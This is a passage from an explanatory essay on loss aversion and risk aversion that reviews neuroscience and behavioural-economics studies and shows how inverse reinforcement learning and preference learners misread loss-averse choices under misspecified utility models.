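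Dopamine looks at first like a better way to change risk aversion. *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency* describes an experiment in which levodopa, a drug that the body turns into dopamine, made people gamble more when they could only gain, but not when a gamble involved losses. Evidence from aging, which weakens the dopamine system, is consistent with this. In *Risk Taking for Potential Reward Decreases across the Lifespan*, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) studied more than 25,000 players of a smartphone game and found that older players gambled less for gains but were no more or less loss averse than younger ones.

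However, levodopa does not seem to work by changing ρ. Rigoli, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine Increases a Value-Independent Gambling Propensity*, separated a general inclination to gamble from a preference that depended on the amounts at stake and the variance, and found that the drug increased only the general inclination. Symmonds, Wright and colleagues (2013), in *Assaying the Effect of Levodopa on the Evaluation of Risk*, likewise found no systematic effect on people's attitudes to variance in two studies of 20 people each. So levodopa appears to change a third factor, an urge to pursue possible rewards largely regardless of how good the gamble is. A value learner with only λ and ρ has no parameter for this urge and would probably mistake it for lower risk aversion.

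Dopamine drugs also change λ in some studies. In *Mechanisms Underlying Dopamine-Induced Risky Choice in Parkinson’s Disease With and Without Depression*, dopamine medication reduced loss aversion more in patients who were more depressed. In *Baseline impulsivity may moderate L-DOPA effects on value-based decision-making*, levodopa made impulsive people less loss averse and others more loss averse, but only among lighter participants. This result came from a post hoc analysis, so it deserves as much caution as the propranolol result. A planned trial, listed as Veeva's *molecular basis of loss aversion*, would test a dopamine booster and propranolol against a placebo in about 60 people, using the same tasks for both drugs.

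### One signal for gains and losses

Brain imaging provides the main argument against separate systems. In *The Neural Basis of Loss Aversion in Decision-Making Under Risk*, Tom, Fox and colleagues (2007) scanned 16 young adults while they considered even-chance gambles with gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20. Activity in the striatum rose with the size of the possible gain and fell more steeply with the size of the possible loss. People with a steeper fall relative to the rise tended to be more loss averse. On this evidence, loss aversion could be a property of a single value signal, without a separate system for losses.

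Charpentier and colleagues found that anxious people were not more loss averse than others, although they should be if fear in the amygdala drove loss aversion. *Neural mediation of greed personality trait on economic risk-taking* cites this result as evidence against the idea that loss aversion comes from an interplay between fear and reward regions. The anxiety study gives some support to the claim that λ and ρ vary separately, but it weakens the most popular explanation of why they do.

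A single signal in the striatum could still have separate sources. If noradrenaline and dopamine both act on the striatum, as Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge propose, a scanner would pick up their combined effect there. All the gambles were also even-chance mixed gambles. On these, the person who subtracts a third of the standard deviation would produce a signal that fell twice as fast for losses as it rose for gains, even without loss aversion. The scans therefore show that the brain responds more steeply to losses than to gains in these gambles, but they can't show whether loss aversion or risk aversion is the cause.

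Later brain-imaging studies have implicated more regions but have not settled the question. Charpentier, De Martino and colleagues (2016), in *Emotion-induced loss aversion and striatal-amygdala coupling in low-anxious individuals*, found that activity in or near the amygdala, as well as in the striatum and part of the frontal cortex, followed a gamble's overall value, including its gains. This would be unexpected if the amygdala specialised in losses. Arioli, Cattaneo and Canessa (2026), in *A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness*, instead describe different roles for the insula and the striatum. Part of the insula, a region involved in negative feelings, responds more strongly to possible losses than to possible gains, while activity in the striatum drops more for losses than it rises for gains. They also cite their own group's 2025 studies, which link λ to the structure of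 the insula and to the brain's white matter.

More correlations of this kind won't answer the question unless researchers also measure risk aversion in the same people. A brain feature that varies with λ is evidence of a separate mechanism only if it doesn't also vary with risk aversion over gains.

### Changing λ by changing the questions

All of this research assumes that λ measures a property of the person. *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (Walasek and Stewart, 2014) argues that much of it comes from the experiment itself. The argument is based on decision by sampling, a theory in which people judge an amount by its rank among other amounts they can recall. If those amounts are $5, $10, $20, $25 and $50, then $12 is larger than two of the five and gets a value of 2/5. When gains run up to $40 and losses only up to $20, a loss of $10 ranks about as high among the losses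 as a gain of $20 does among the gains, so the theory predicts that people will behave as if λ were 2. Tom and colleagues used those ranges, and the median λ in their study was 1.93.

Walasek and Stewart varied the ranges in two online experiments, which recruited 781 people in total and used hypothetical money. They then varied them in a laboratory experiment in which 88 people could win or lose a tenth of the stated amounts.

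| Largest gain and largest loss | Median λ, first online experiment | Median λ, second online experiment | Median λ, laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 and $20 | 1.79 | 1.59 | 1.81 |
| $20 and $20 | 1.00 | 1.01 | not tested |
| $40 and $40 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| $20 and $40 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

A further experiment extended one of the ranges to $60. λ rose to 2.28 when gains had the larger range. When losses had the larger range, λ was 1.01, although the theory predicted a value well below 1.

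André and de Langhe (2021), in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*, object that each group faced different gambles. When they analysed only the gambles that all the groups had seen, the differences in λ vanished. With curvature, different gambles could produce different estimates from the same attitudes. Walasek and Stewart assumed that value rises linearly with money, but suppose a person has λ = 1 and ρ = 0.7. When the range of gains is twice as wide as the range of losses, each extra dollar of gain adds less value on average, because the curve flattens. Fitting a straight line to this person's choices would then give a λ of about 2^0.3, or 1.23. With the ranges swapped, it would give about 0.81. Curvature of this size could therefore explain all of the apparent reversal, but well under half of the rise above 1 in the first row.

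Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021), in *Loss aversion does disappear and reverse*, accept that λ does not differ on the shared gambles, but reply that estimates of λ are unreliable and that a simple count of the shared gambles people accepted still supports their original conclusion. In a rejoinder, *How (Not) To Test Theory With Data*, André and de Langhe urge researchers to look for data that only the theory being tested predicts. The range results don't meet that standard, since ordinary curvature predicts some of the same pattern. Both sides agree that a fitted λ depends on which gambles the person saw, and this is the point that matters for a value learner.

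Recent experience also seems to affect loss aversion. In *The Effect of Wealth Shocks on Loss Aversion*, people who had just lost money were more loss averse if they believed their own decisions had caused the loss than if they thought it was random. None of this explains why De Martino and colleagues' patients differed from their controls, since both groups considered the same kind of gambles, but it is a reason to be cautious about the exact figures and the word "eliminates".

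### A bias towards saying no

Some people may refuse gambles because they are biased toward refusing, rather than because they weigh losses more heavily or dislike spread. In process models, which describe how a decision unfolds over time, evidence for and against a gamble builds up until it reaches a threshold for accepting or refusing, and a person can start closer to the threshold for refusing. Suppose someone weighs gains and losses equally but accepts a mixed gamble only if the gain exceeds the loss by at least $5. They need a possible gain of $10 to risk losing $5, which looks like a λ of 2, and a possible gain of $25 to risk losing $20, which looks like a λ of 1.25. A learner without a term for this bias will infer that loss aversion shrinks as the stakes grow.

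Walasek and Stewart included a term for a general bias towards refusing gambles, and their median λ was still between 1.6 and 1.8 when they used Tom and colleagues' ranges. Such a bias therefore can't fully explain the loss aversion they measured. Charpentier and colleagues' model had no such term, so any general reluctance to gamble would have affected their estimates of λ and ρ. Their timing data suggest there may have been some. Anxious participants took the sure option slightly faster than healthy ones did (1.13 seconds compared with 1.25) but were about equally fast when they gambled. An initial bias towards the sure option would produce that pattern, although the difference could be due to chance. If there was such a bias, part of what the study measured as risk aversion was a habit of refusing gambles.

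De Martino and colleagues' tentative conclusion that the two attitudes are partly separable still seems right, but the support comes more from people's choices than from brain evidence. Data from two patients could not establish it alone, and the brain scans add little. The most useful missing result is an intervention that reliably changes ρ without changing λ. A value learner can use two parameters without waiting for that result, because a person's caution over gains poorly predicts how they treat losses. However, it should be slower to assume that either parameter will stay the same when the amounts on offer change.

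## What goes wrong when one utility function is fitted to such choices?

Suppose someone with λ = 2 and ρ = 0.7 chooses D over C because C could cost them $4. A learner has to explain this choice, but its designers gave it no reference point. It has only exponential utility, a common smooth form:

u(x) = (1 − exp(−ax)) / a

Here x is an amount of money and a, measured per dollar, describes the person's attitude to risk. When a is positive, the function flattens as money grows and ranks gambles exactly as −exp(−ax) does. When a is negative, the function gets steeper as money grows and the person likes risk. As a approaches zero, u(x) approaches x. The person's wealth never affects the ranking, so the learner doesn't need to know it.

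Many learners lack even this. Lazzati and Metelli (2024) point out in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* that most IRL models assume a risk-neutral person. If the reward is money, such a learner cannot explain the choice of D, because C and D both average $5.

### Two wrong readings of D

For a positive a, D beats C only if

0.9 + 0.1 × exp(−50a) < 0.5 × exp(−14a) + 0.5 × exp(4a)

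At a = 0.05 the left side is 0.908 and the right side is 0.859, so C is better. The term exp(4a), which comes from C's $4 loss, grows with a and makes D better once a exceeds about 0.12. For any negative a, D is better because it has the wider spread. The learner can therefore conclude that a is either below zero or above about 0.12.

If a is below zero, the function implies that the person seeks risk. At a = −0.02, for example, D would be worth a sure $7.93, so the learner would expect the person to turn down $7 to keep D. But this person values D at $1.86.

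A value of a above 0.12 implies an extraordinarily cautious person. A coin flip between losing L dollars and winning any amount is worth taking only if 0.5 × exp(aL) is below 1, which at a = 0.12 rules out every loss above $5.78. The learner would therefore predict that the person refuses a coin flip that risks $6 to win a million dollars, and prefers a sure $6 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. The real person accepts a coin flip that risks $6 once the possible gain passes about $16, and values the even chance of $1,000 at about $371.

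More data can rule out both readings without supplying a better one. Suppose the learner also observes the same person taking a sure $5 over D and accepting a coin flip for +$20 or −$6. With λ = 2 and ρ = 0.7, that flip is worth 0.57, so they should accept it. A negative a can't explain taking the sure $5, an a above 0.12 can't explain accepting the coin flip, and any a in between can't explain the earlier choice of D over C. No value of a produces all three choices, even though they are consistent with one another.

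Other utility functions share the exponential form's problem. Anyone who chooses by a utility function that flattens with wealth, and who would refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 at every level of wealth, must also refuse every coin flip that risks $1,000, whatever the prize. A person with λ = 2 refuses the first bet but would take many of the second kind.

### No function of wealth gives both American choices

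Even a more flexible utility function, which could be steep in some places and flat in others as long as more money is always better, doesn't solve the problem. Two majority choices that Chapman and colleagues found in the US population show why. Most people accepted a coin flip to win $10 or lose $12, and most preferred a sure $5.90 to a coin flip for $15 or nothing.

Let U be any increasing function of total wealth, and suppose someone makes both choices at every wealth level W. Accepting the first flip means that

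U(W + 10) − U(W) > U(W) − U(W − 12)

The $12 below W includes the $10 just below W, so the next $10 must add more utility than the last $10 did. As the person gets richer, each additional $10 adds more utility than the one before.

Taking the sure $5.90 means that

U(W + 5.90) − U(W) > U(W + 15) − U(W + 5.90)

The right-hand side covers $9.10, which is more than another $5.90. So successive $5.90 steps shrink.

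Two adjacent $590 stretches each contain exactly 59 steps of $10, so the upper stretch must add more utility than the lower one. But each also contains exactly 100 steps of $5.90, so the upper stretch must add less. Both can't be true, so no such function exists.

This proof assumes that the person makes the same two choices across about $1,200 of wealth, but people may choose differently when they are $1,200 richer. A tighter version needs only four choices, at wealth levels no more than $12 apart, and few people would change their minds about such bets after finding $12. If the person takes the sure $5.90 at W, at W + 5.90 and at W + 11.80, then four successive $5.90 steps, starting from W, add less and less utility, so the top two together add less than the bottom two. If the person also accepts the +$10 or −$12 flip at W + 12, then the $10 above that point add more utility than the $12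 below it. Those $10 lie inside the top two steps, and those $12 contain the bottom two, so the top two steps must add more than the bottom two, which is the same contradiction as before.

The survey didn't test this directly, because no one was asked the same questions at different levels of wealth. But for anyone who makes both choices, the proof now requires only a very small assumption.

One utility function can fit both choices at a single wealth level. The prospect-theory value function with λ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7 predicts both, and a learner could treat it as a function of wealth with a kink at the person's current balance. If the balance then changes by $12, the kink is no longer at the current balance. To keep predicting the person's choices, the learner would have to move the kink to the new balance, which amounts to giving the person a reference point.

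### How noise hides the pattern

A learner with a noise parameter won't report a contradiction, because it can always explain a choice that doesn't fit as a slip.

Suppose a person makes both of the American majority choices every time, and the learner fits an exponential utility function by adjusting both a and β. The +$10 or −$12 flip is attractive only if a is below about −0.017, and the sure $5.90 is attractive only if a is above about 0.059. Between those values, the function ranks the person's choice as the worse option both times. Outside them, it gets one choice right but the other wrong by a larger margin. If the data contain equal numbers of the two choices, the β that makes the data most probable is exactly zero for every value of a, so the fitted model describes a perfectly consistent person as choosing at random.

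The result is the same if the learner pools the answers of the whole US sample, in which about 60 percent of people made each choice. At β = 0 the value of a does not affect the predictions, so the learner also learns nothing about anyone's attitude to risk.

A utility function that fits poorly usually still predicts some choices correctly. Suppose it picks the right option in 90 percent of choices, and the options always differ by 1 unit of utility. The best-fitting β is then ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. With 75 percent right, it is about 1.1. Because β here depends only on the share of correct predictions, it can't be used to tell whether the errors are scattered at random because the person is a little careless, or all concern gambles that can lose money because the learner is consistently wrong about that kind of gamble.

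Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, found something similar in a simulated driving task. Their simulated driver planned its route well but tended to overlook ice. They fitted an IRL learner to 100 of its journeys and let the learner adjust β, the discount rate, a rate of completely random actions and an extra reward for driving on ice between traffic cones. The fitted driver was noisier than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original used two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted driver used the first and largely avoided the second. Although this bias was in attention rather than in attitudes to loss, the learner again added noise and still missed the pattern.

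A low β can be a sign that the model is wrong. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) built a robot arm that estimates β together with the person's goals. If someone pushes the arm down to keep a cup near the table, and the robot's model doesn't include distance from the table, then no goal it can represent explains the push. The estimated β falls, and the push has less effect on what the robot does. This is safer than confidently learning the wrong goal. But Bobu and colleagues warn that when a wrong model can explain the input fairly well, the robot will treat the error as slight noise, and that this is more likely with more flexible models. For example, until the person who chose D makes more choices, an a above 0.12 explains D without any noise, so β doesn't indicate a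 problem.

Noise can also differ between kinds of question. If a person has λ = 2, for instance, their effective β is twice as high when choosing between losses as when choosing between gains. A learner with a single β has to treat the extra consistency as a bigger difference in what the person wants. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that uneven consistency can make the Bradley–Terry model used in RLHF rank items wrongly. In one example, people attend ten times as closely when comparing items B and C as when comparing A and C. A majority picks the better item in every pair, yet the fitted scores put B above A even though A is better. Unlimited data would not correct the error. Xing attributes the uneven consistency to limited attention, but the same error can arise whenever the effective β varies from pair to pair.

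Xing also points out that an even split of votes can mean either that the options are nearly equal in value or that people have trouble noticing an important difference. Conflicting attitudes can also produce an even split. Someone with ρ = 0.7 and λ = 1.23 is split evenly between C and D because their dislike of C's loss almost exactly offsets what they would gain by taking C. If C's loss or D's prize were slightly larger, they would clearly prefer D, which a learner that had recorded general indifference would not predict.

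### A test with simulated users

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, used a simulated robot moving among pedestrians to measure how much worse the wrong model performs. The robot could go forward, slow down, stop or turn. For each action in each scene, they simulated 50 possible outcomes and recorded five features, including the robot's progress, the number of collisions and how far pedestrians had to step aside. A hidden set of weights turned the features into a reward, with the largest weights on progress (0.30) and collisions (−0.25).

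Simulated users then compared pairs of actions. One type followed expected utility. A second followed prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates for the value function, including λ = 2.25. A third had stronger distortions, with λ = 3. Tung and colleagues trained two learners on each user's comparisons. One learner assumed expected utility, and the other estimated the prospect theory parameters along with the weights.

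Each learner had lower regret on users of its own type. Regret measures how much worse the learner's chosen actions were than the user's. With expected-utility users, the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters gave it more to estimate and no benefit. With both kinds of prospect-theory user, the prospect-theory learner had much lower regret, which kept falling as it received more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher.

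Probability weighting helps to explain why more data didn't fix the expected-utility learner. For the users with the strongest distortions, a 1 percent chance of the worst outcome counts as about 12 percent, and a 20 percent chance counts as about 28 percent. If the worst outcome is a collision, a learner that uses the undistorted probabilities can't match both reactions with a single weight on collisions. It would have to make collisions about 12 times as bad to match the first reaction, but only 1.4 times as bad to match the second.

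The experiment shows less about real people because it had no human subjects, and the prospect-theory learner used the same formula that generated the simulated users' choices. That learner was therefore almost certain to succeed once it had enough data. The results also come from only five random seeds. The simulated users combined loss aversion, curvature and probability weighting, so the regret figures can't show how much of the damage loss aversion causes by itself.

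The way Tung and colleagues measure regret raises a deeper problem. They compare the value of the action the true user model would choose with the value of the action the learner chooses. If the true user model also supplies these values, the standard for judging the learner includes the user's loss aversion and distorted probabilities. Suppose C were improved to pay +$16 or −$4, for an average of $6. The person with λ = 2 and ρ = 0.7 would still choose D, which averages $5. By that person's value function, a learner that picks D has no regret, and one that picks C has a regret of 0.70, even though C earns the person a dollar more on average.

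That standard is right if people's distortions are part of what they want. If the hidden weights alone describe what is good for them, the standard is wrong, because a robot could learn the weights perfectly, maximise the average reward and still score worse than one that copied the user's exaggerated fear of a rare collision. Tung and colleagues conclude that the prospect-theory learner can separate a person's reward weights from their sensitivity to risk. Low regret doesn't establish that, because a learner could have the wrong weights and the wrong λ and still choose the same actions. Tung and colleagues knew the true weights, so comparing the learned weights with the true ones would have been a more direct test.

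### How wrong can the model be?

Every model of human choice is wrong to some degree, so researchers have also asked how much error a learner can tolerate. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports a discouraging result for the worst case and a more hopeful one for ordinary cases.

Hong and colleagues' worst case concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. They prove that, for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, a person's behaviour could be arbitrarily close to the model while the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. In the proof, the person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. These departures hardly affect the person's overall behaviour, but they affect all the data the learner has. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely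 to exist, because the errors would have to match the data perfectly.

The hopeful result requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once an action starts to become less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it can't become more attractive again as the parameter keeps rising. If this condition holds for both the person and the model, the average squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average difference between the person's behaviour and the model's. The limit on the error therefore shrinks as the model gets closer to the person's behaviour.

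Hong and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Some simulated players underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others cared too little about the future. The researchers also recorded 10 human players, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. As the learner's model moved closer to the players' real behaviour, the error in the reward it inferred shrank, and they saw no case in which a small error in the model caused a disastrous error in the reward.

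None of these players was loss averse, and the choice between C and D fails the condition. As a rises from below zero, the exponential learner first predicts D, then C, and then D again above 0.12. Log-concavity forbids D from becoming less attractive and then more attractive in this way, and this reversal is why a single choice led to two opposite readings. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover this learner. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that also breaks the condition, and they warn that relying on the guarantee where it doesn't apply could lead to very bad inferences that nobody notices.

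*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines which errors about human behavior each standard model can tolerate, given unlimited data. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates none. The noisy-rational model recovers a reward that correctly identifies the best course of action as long as the person's most frequent action in every situation is the best one. It gets the full ranking of possible courses of action right only if the person matches the model in every respect except the value of β.

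Loss aversion does less harm when it only weakens a preference than when it reverses one. Suppose that only average winnings matter to the person. With λ = 2 and ρ = 1, they accept a coin flip for +$30 or −$10, as they should, and the learner's recommendation will be right. But the learner will undervalue the bet, because the person values it at 5 and its average is $10. When the same person prefers D to the improved C, they choose the worse gamble more often, and the learner will recommend it.

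*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises this work as showing that a wrong model of behaviour almost always produces a wrong reward function. That is fair for the full ranking but too strong for the best course of action. A wrong value of β changes neither, because it only rescales the reward. But this result applies only to a person who really is noisy-rational, so it doesn't make it safe to fit a loss-averse person by raising the noise level.

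In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) later measured the size of the errors and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the distance between the parameters of the true reward and the learned one. Two rewards can be very close by that measure and still rank everything in opposite orders, if both are small and one is the negative of the other. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance from 0 to 1 that is zero only when two rewards rank all courses of action identically.

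By this measure, no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward can guarantee accurate results if the person's behaviour changes even slightly. One reason is that two people with opposite but very weak preferences can behave almost identically, so a slight change can make one look like the other. Assuming a slightly wrong discount rate (how much the person values later rewards relative to earlier ones) also removes any guarantee that the error will be below 0.5, a distance at which two rewards have almost nothing in common.

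These results are compatible with Hong and colleagues' experiments. Skalse and Abate show that a learner can't rule out large errors across all possible rewards, while the experiments found no large errors for a few particular rewards and biases. Limiting the possible rewards in advance may remove some of the worst cases, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, but only if the true reward is still among those left. The lack of a guarantee matters for a system that makes important decisions for people. The experiments are more useful for estimating how often errors occur, but they haven't yet covered attitudes to loss.

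The theory has not covered such choices in detail either. In AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), a plain-language account of their first paper, Skalse and Abate list prospect theory among the more realistic models still to analyse. Their longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), still describes most IRL as assuming that people are risk-neutral. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a newer guarantee that a learned reward carries over to new settings about as well as the person's own behaviour allows. But the guarantee applies only if some reward close to the true one would explain that behaviour. If rewards depend only on total wealth, no reward explains the behaviour of someone who makes both of the American majority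 choices as their wealth changes by a few dollars, so the guarantee does not apply.

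## Can choices alone show which attitude is at work and what the person values?

A learner with the right formula for choice can still infer the wrong parameters, because people with different attitudes can give the same answers. Suppose the learner uses the prospect-theory value function and only asks whether a person would accept coin flips that each have a possible gain and a possible loss. The person accepts when the gain divided by the loss is greater than λ^(1/ρ), which equals 2 for all three people in this table.

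| λ | ρ | Gain needed to risk $10 | Sure amount worth as much as an even chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | $20 | $50 |
| 1.62 | 0.7 | $20 | $37 |
| 1.41 | 0.5 | $20 | $25 |

The learner can't tell from the answers which of these people gave them, but it would need to know before advising that person on other choices. If offered a choice between $30 for sure and a 50% chance of $100, the person with ρ = 0.5 would want the $30 and the other two would want to gamble.

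How often people make mistakes is also evidence about their attitudes. Suppose a person with ρ = 1 and a person with ρ = 0.5 each accept a coin flip for +$30 or −$10 about 73 percent of the time. If the stakes rise to +$120 or −$40, the noisy-rational model predicts that the first will accept 98 percent of the time and the second only 88 percent, because a curved value function makes the extra money count for less. But someone with ρ = 1 whose β halved at the higher stakes, perhaps because large sums are harder to compare, would also accept 88 percent of the time. Estimates of ρ based on these rates are therefore only as reliable as the learner's assumptions about noise.

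Gain-only questions work better, since λ doesn't affect the answers if the person counts gains and losses from zero. Someone who takes a sure $45 over an even chance of $100, but prefers the gamble to a sure $30, has a ρ between about 0.58 and 0.87. If they also accept a coin flip only when the gain is at least twice the loss, their λ is between about 1.49 and 1.83. More questions would narrow both ranges.

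Without such questions, researchers often assume that ρ = 1 and estimate λ from coin flips alone. Walasek and Stewart, in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, show that this method works badly even when the assumption is true, because λ is hard to distinguish from a general reluctance to gamble. For example, suppose one person accepts a coin flip when the gain is at least twice the loss, and another accepts when the gain is at least $4 more than 1.5 times the loss. If gains and losses each run from $2 to $20 in steps of $2, the two people give the same answer to 96 of the 100 possible gambles.

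Walasek and Stewart simulated people answering those 100 questions and then tried to recover their parameters. When the true λ was 2.25, the estimate was below 1.99 in 30 percent of cases and above 2.62 in another 30 percent. The number of gambles a person accepted was much easier to recover. In a second simulation, with a true λ of 1.26, the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.21 after 64 questions and 0.07 after 640. Walasek and Stewart call estimating an individual's λ this way futile, which is fair for an experiment of ordinary length. More coin-flip questions do shrink the error, roughly as they would for any average, but they do far less to separate λ from ρ.

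### Choosing the most informative question

A learner can get more from a short interview by choosing each question based on the previous answers. Chapman and colleagues did this in their US survey with a program called Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE). *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works.

DOSE starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible combination of λ, ρ and noise. The 2018 version treated all values of λ from 0 to 4.6 and all values of ρ from 0.2 to 1.7 as equally likely. For every question it could ask, DOSE calculates how much the answer would change these probabilities on average, and it asks the question with the largest expected change. It then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

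new probability ∝ old probability × chance that such a person would give this answer

The program repeats these steps until it has asked a set number of questions or its estimates are precise enough. Each question offers a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. In some questions, the outcomes are a gain or nothing, and the alternative is a sure amount. In the others, the outcomes are a gain or a loss, and the alternative is to receive nothing.

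Suppose the person is equally likely to be any of the three in the table and picks the option they prefer 90 percent of the time. Asking whether they would accept a coin flip for +$30 or −$10 would be useless, because all three have the same preference. A choice between a sure $30 and an even chance of $100 is more informative. If the person takes the $30, the probability that their ρ is 0.5 rises from 33 to 82 percent.

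But that answer may have been a mistake, and the person's ρ may really be 1. The next DOSE question would be similar, say with a sure $28. If the person gambles, all three possibilities are equally likely again. If they then gamble rather than take a sure $45, the probability of ρ = 1 rises to 82 percent. A simpler method that ruled out every value inconsistent with an answer would have eliminated ρ = 1 after the first question and never restored it.

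Chapman and colleagues tested DOSE on 140 choices that each of 120 students had made in earlier experiments, letting the program decide the order in which to look at them. After 20 choices, its estimates were on average within about 12 percent of the estimates from all 140. With a random order, the gap was 21 to 22 percent. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) also reports that DOSE was about twice as accurate as established methods in simulations. The test with students shows how quickly DOSE gets close to the estimates from the full set of choices, but those estimates may themselves be wrong if the formula is wrong.

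Walasek and Stewart also object that, because estimates of λ vary with the gambles on offer, comparing people requires giving everyone the same questions, which rules out adaptive methods like DOSE. A value learner that serves one person has less need to compare people, but its estimates must still carry over to new choices. Walasek and Stewart cite work in which parameters fitted to one random half of a set of choices agreed poorly with those fitted to the other half.

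### Other explanations of the same answers

Gain-only questions isolate ρ only if the person counts gains from zero. Suppose someone with λ = 2 and ρ = 1 counts from whatever sure amount is on offer. If they turn down a sure $33 for an even chance of $100, they stand to gain $67 or lose $33, and they weigh the loss double, so they are almost indifferent. A learner that assumed they were counting from zero would estimate ρ = 0.63 and, from their choices about coin flips, λ = 1.55. These wrong values correctly predict the person's preferred option in every question DOSE can ask, so asking more of them would not expose the error.

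A question with two different prizes would expose the learner's error. This person would accept as little as a sure $60 in place of an even chance of $100 or $40, while the learner's wrong parameters predict about $67. But a pessimist who has no special dislike of losses, and who gives the worse outcome of any coin flip twice the weight of the better one, would also accept $60. The two people would make the same choice between any coin flip and any sure amount. They would also agree at other probabilities if the pessimist treated a probability p of the better outcome as p / (2 − p).

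The learner could distinguish the pessimist from the loss-averse person by offering two gambles and no sure amount, for instance an even chance of $60 or $40 against an even chance of $110 or nothing. The pessimist prefers the first gamble, while the loss-averse person prefers the second if they measure gains and losses from zero when no sure amount is offered. Each new type of question rules out some explanations, but the learner must always assume something about the reference point or the probability weights to interpret the answer.

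Published estimates show signs of the same difficulty. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 sets of prospect-theory estimates from 166 papers. It left out λ but compared curvature with two features of probability weighting. Studies that found more curvature also tended to find that people were more sensitive to differences in probability (a correlation of 0.22) and slightly less optimistic in how they weighted probabilities (−0.14).

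We would expect the positive correlation if the parameters were hard to separate. When someone turns down a gamble with a high chance of winning, either curvature or underweighting of high probabilities can explain the refusal in a fitted model, so more of one means less of the other. The negative correlation doesn't fit this explanation, because a model that overestimated curvature would need more optimistic weights to predict the same choices. Imai and colleagues mention real psychological links and unmeasured differences between studies as other possible causes, but the data aren't enough to tell which is right.

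The method of asking matters more than either correlation. Studies that used lists of sure amounts to measure a gamble's worth to people found an exponent ρ about 0.25 higher than studies that used simple choices between two options. Suppose one method gives ρ = 0.67, the average for gains, and the other gives 0.92. A person who needs a gain of twice the loss would have a λ of 1.59 by the first estimate and 1.89 by the second. Imai and colleagues warn that other differences between the studies could explain the gap, but a learner that measured ρ by one method and λ by another would still risk error.

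### Values or mistakes

Suppose better questions have solved all of these problems, and the learner knows that a person has λ = 2 and ρ = 1. The person refuses a coin flip that would win them $15 or lose them $10. It still isn't clear whether the learner should help them avoid such bets or overcome their reluctance.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain why choices alone are not enough in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes the person's skill, biases and errors. A learner observes only the behaviour and must infer both parts from it.

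At least two pairs fit the person who refuses the coin flip:

- The person minds losing $10 twice as much as they would enjoy winning $10, and they plan perfectly. Taking the bet would make them worse off by 2.50 units on average.
- The person cares only about money, but their planner doubles every loss when it compares options. Taking the bet would make them better off by $2.50 on average.

Both pairs predict the same answer to every question about gambles and, if β is the same, the same mistakes. There are also pairs in between. For example, the person might really mind losses 1.25 times as much as gains and exaggerate them by a further factor of 1.6, which also gives a λ of 2.

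Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the problem arises for any behaviour and any reward function, because some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. Their proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour. A person's choices are consistent even with hating money, if their planner is bad enough.

More data can't help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. This makes the problem worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, some of which a learner can resolve by watching a rational person in enough different environments. It is also worse than the problem Steinhardt and Evans describe, in which someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that thinks the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the first 99 days correctly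 but gets the last day wrong, which exposes its mistake, whereas the two accounts of the loss-averse person predict the same choices in every situation.

Without assumptions about the planner, whatever a system does on the person's behalf, some reward function consistent with their behaviour would give it a regret of at least half the largest possible.

### Why the simplest explanation need not be true

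When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. A learner could do the same by preferring the pair of planner and reward function that can be described by the shortest computer program. The idea that someone hates money but always plans against their own interests seems needlessly complicated, so one might expect this test to reject it.

Favoring the simplest explanation of a person's choices doesn't show what the person values. Any pair of reward function and planner has an opposite that produces the same choices, made by reversing the sign of the reward function and having the planner reverse it back. This takes very little extra code, so a person's true wants and their exact opposite are about equally simple. The same reasoning applies to loss aversion. Both explanations of why the person refuses the coin flip need an instruction to double losses, and moving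 it from the reward function to the planner hardly changes the program's length.

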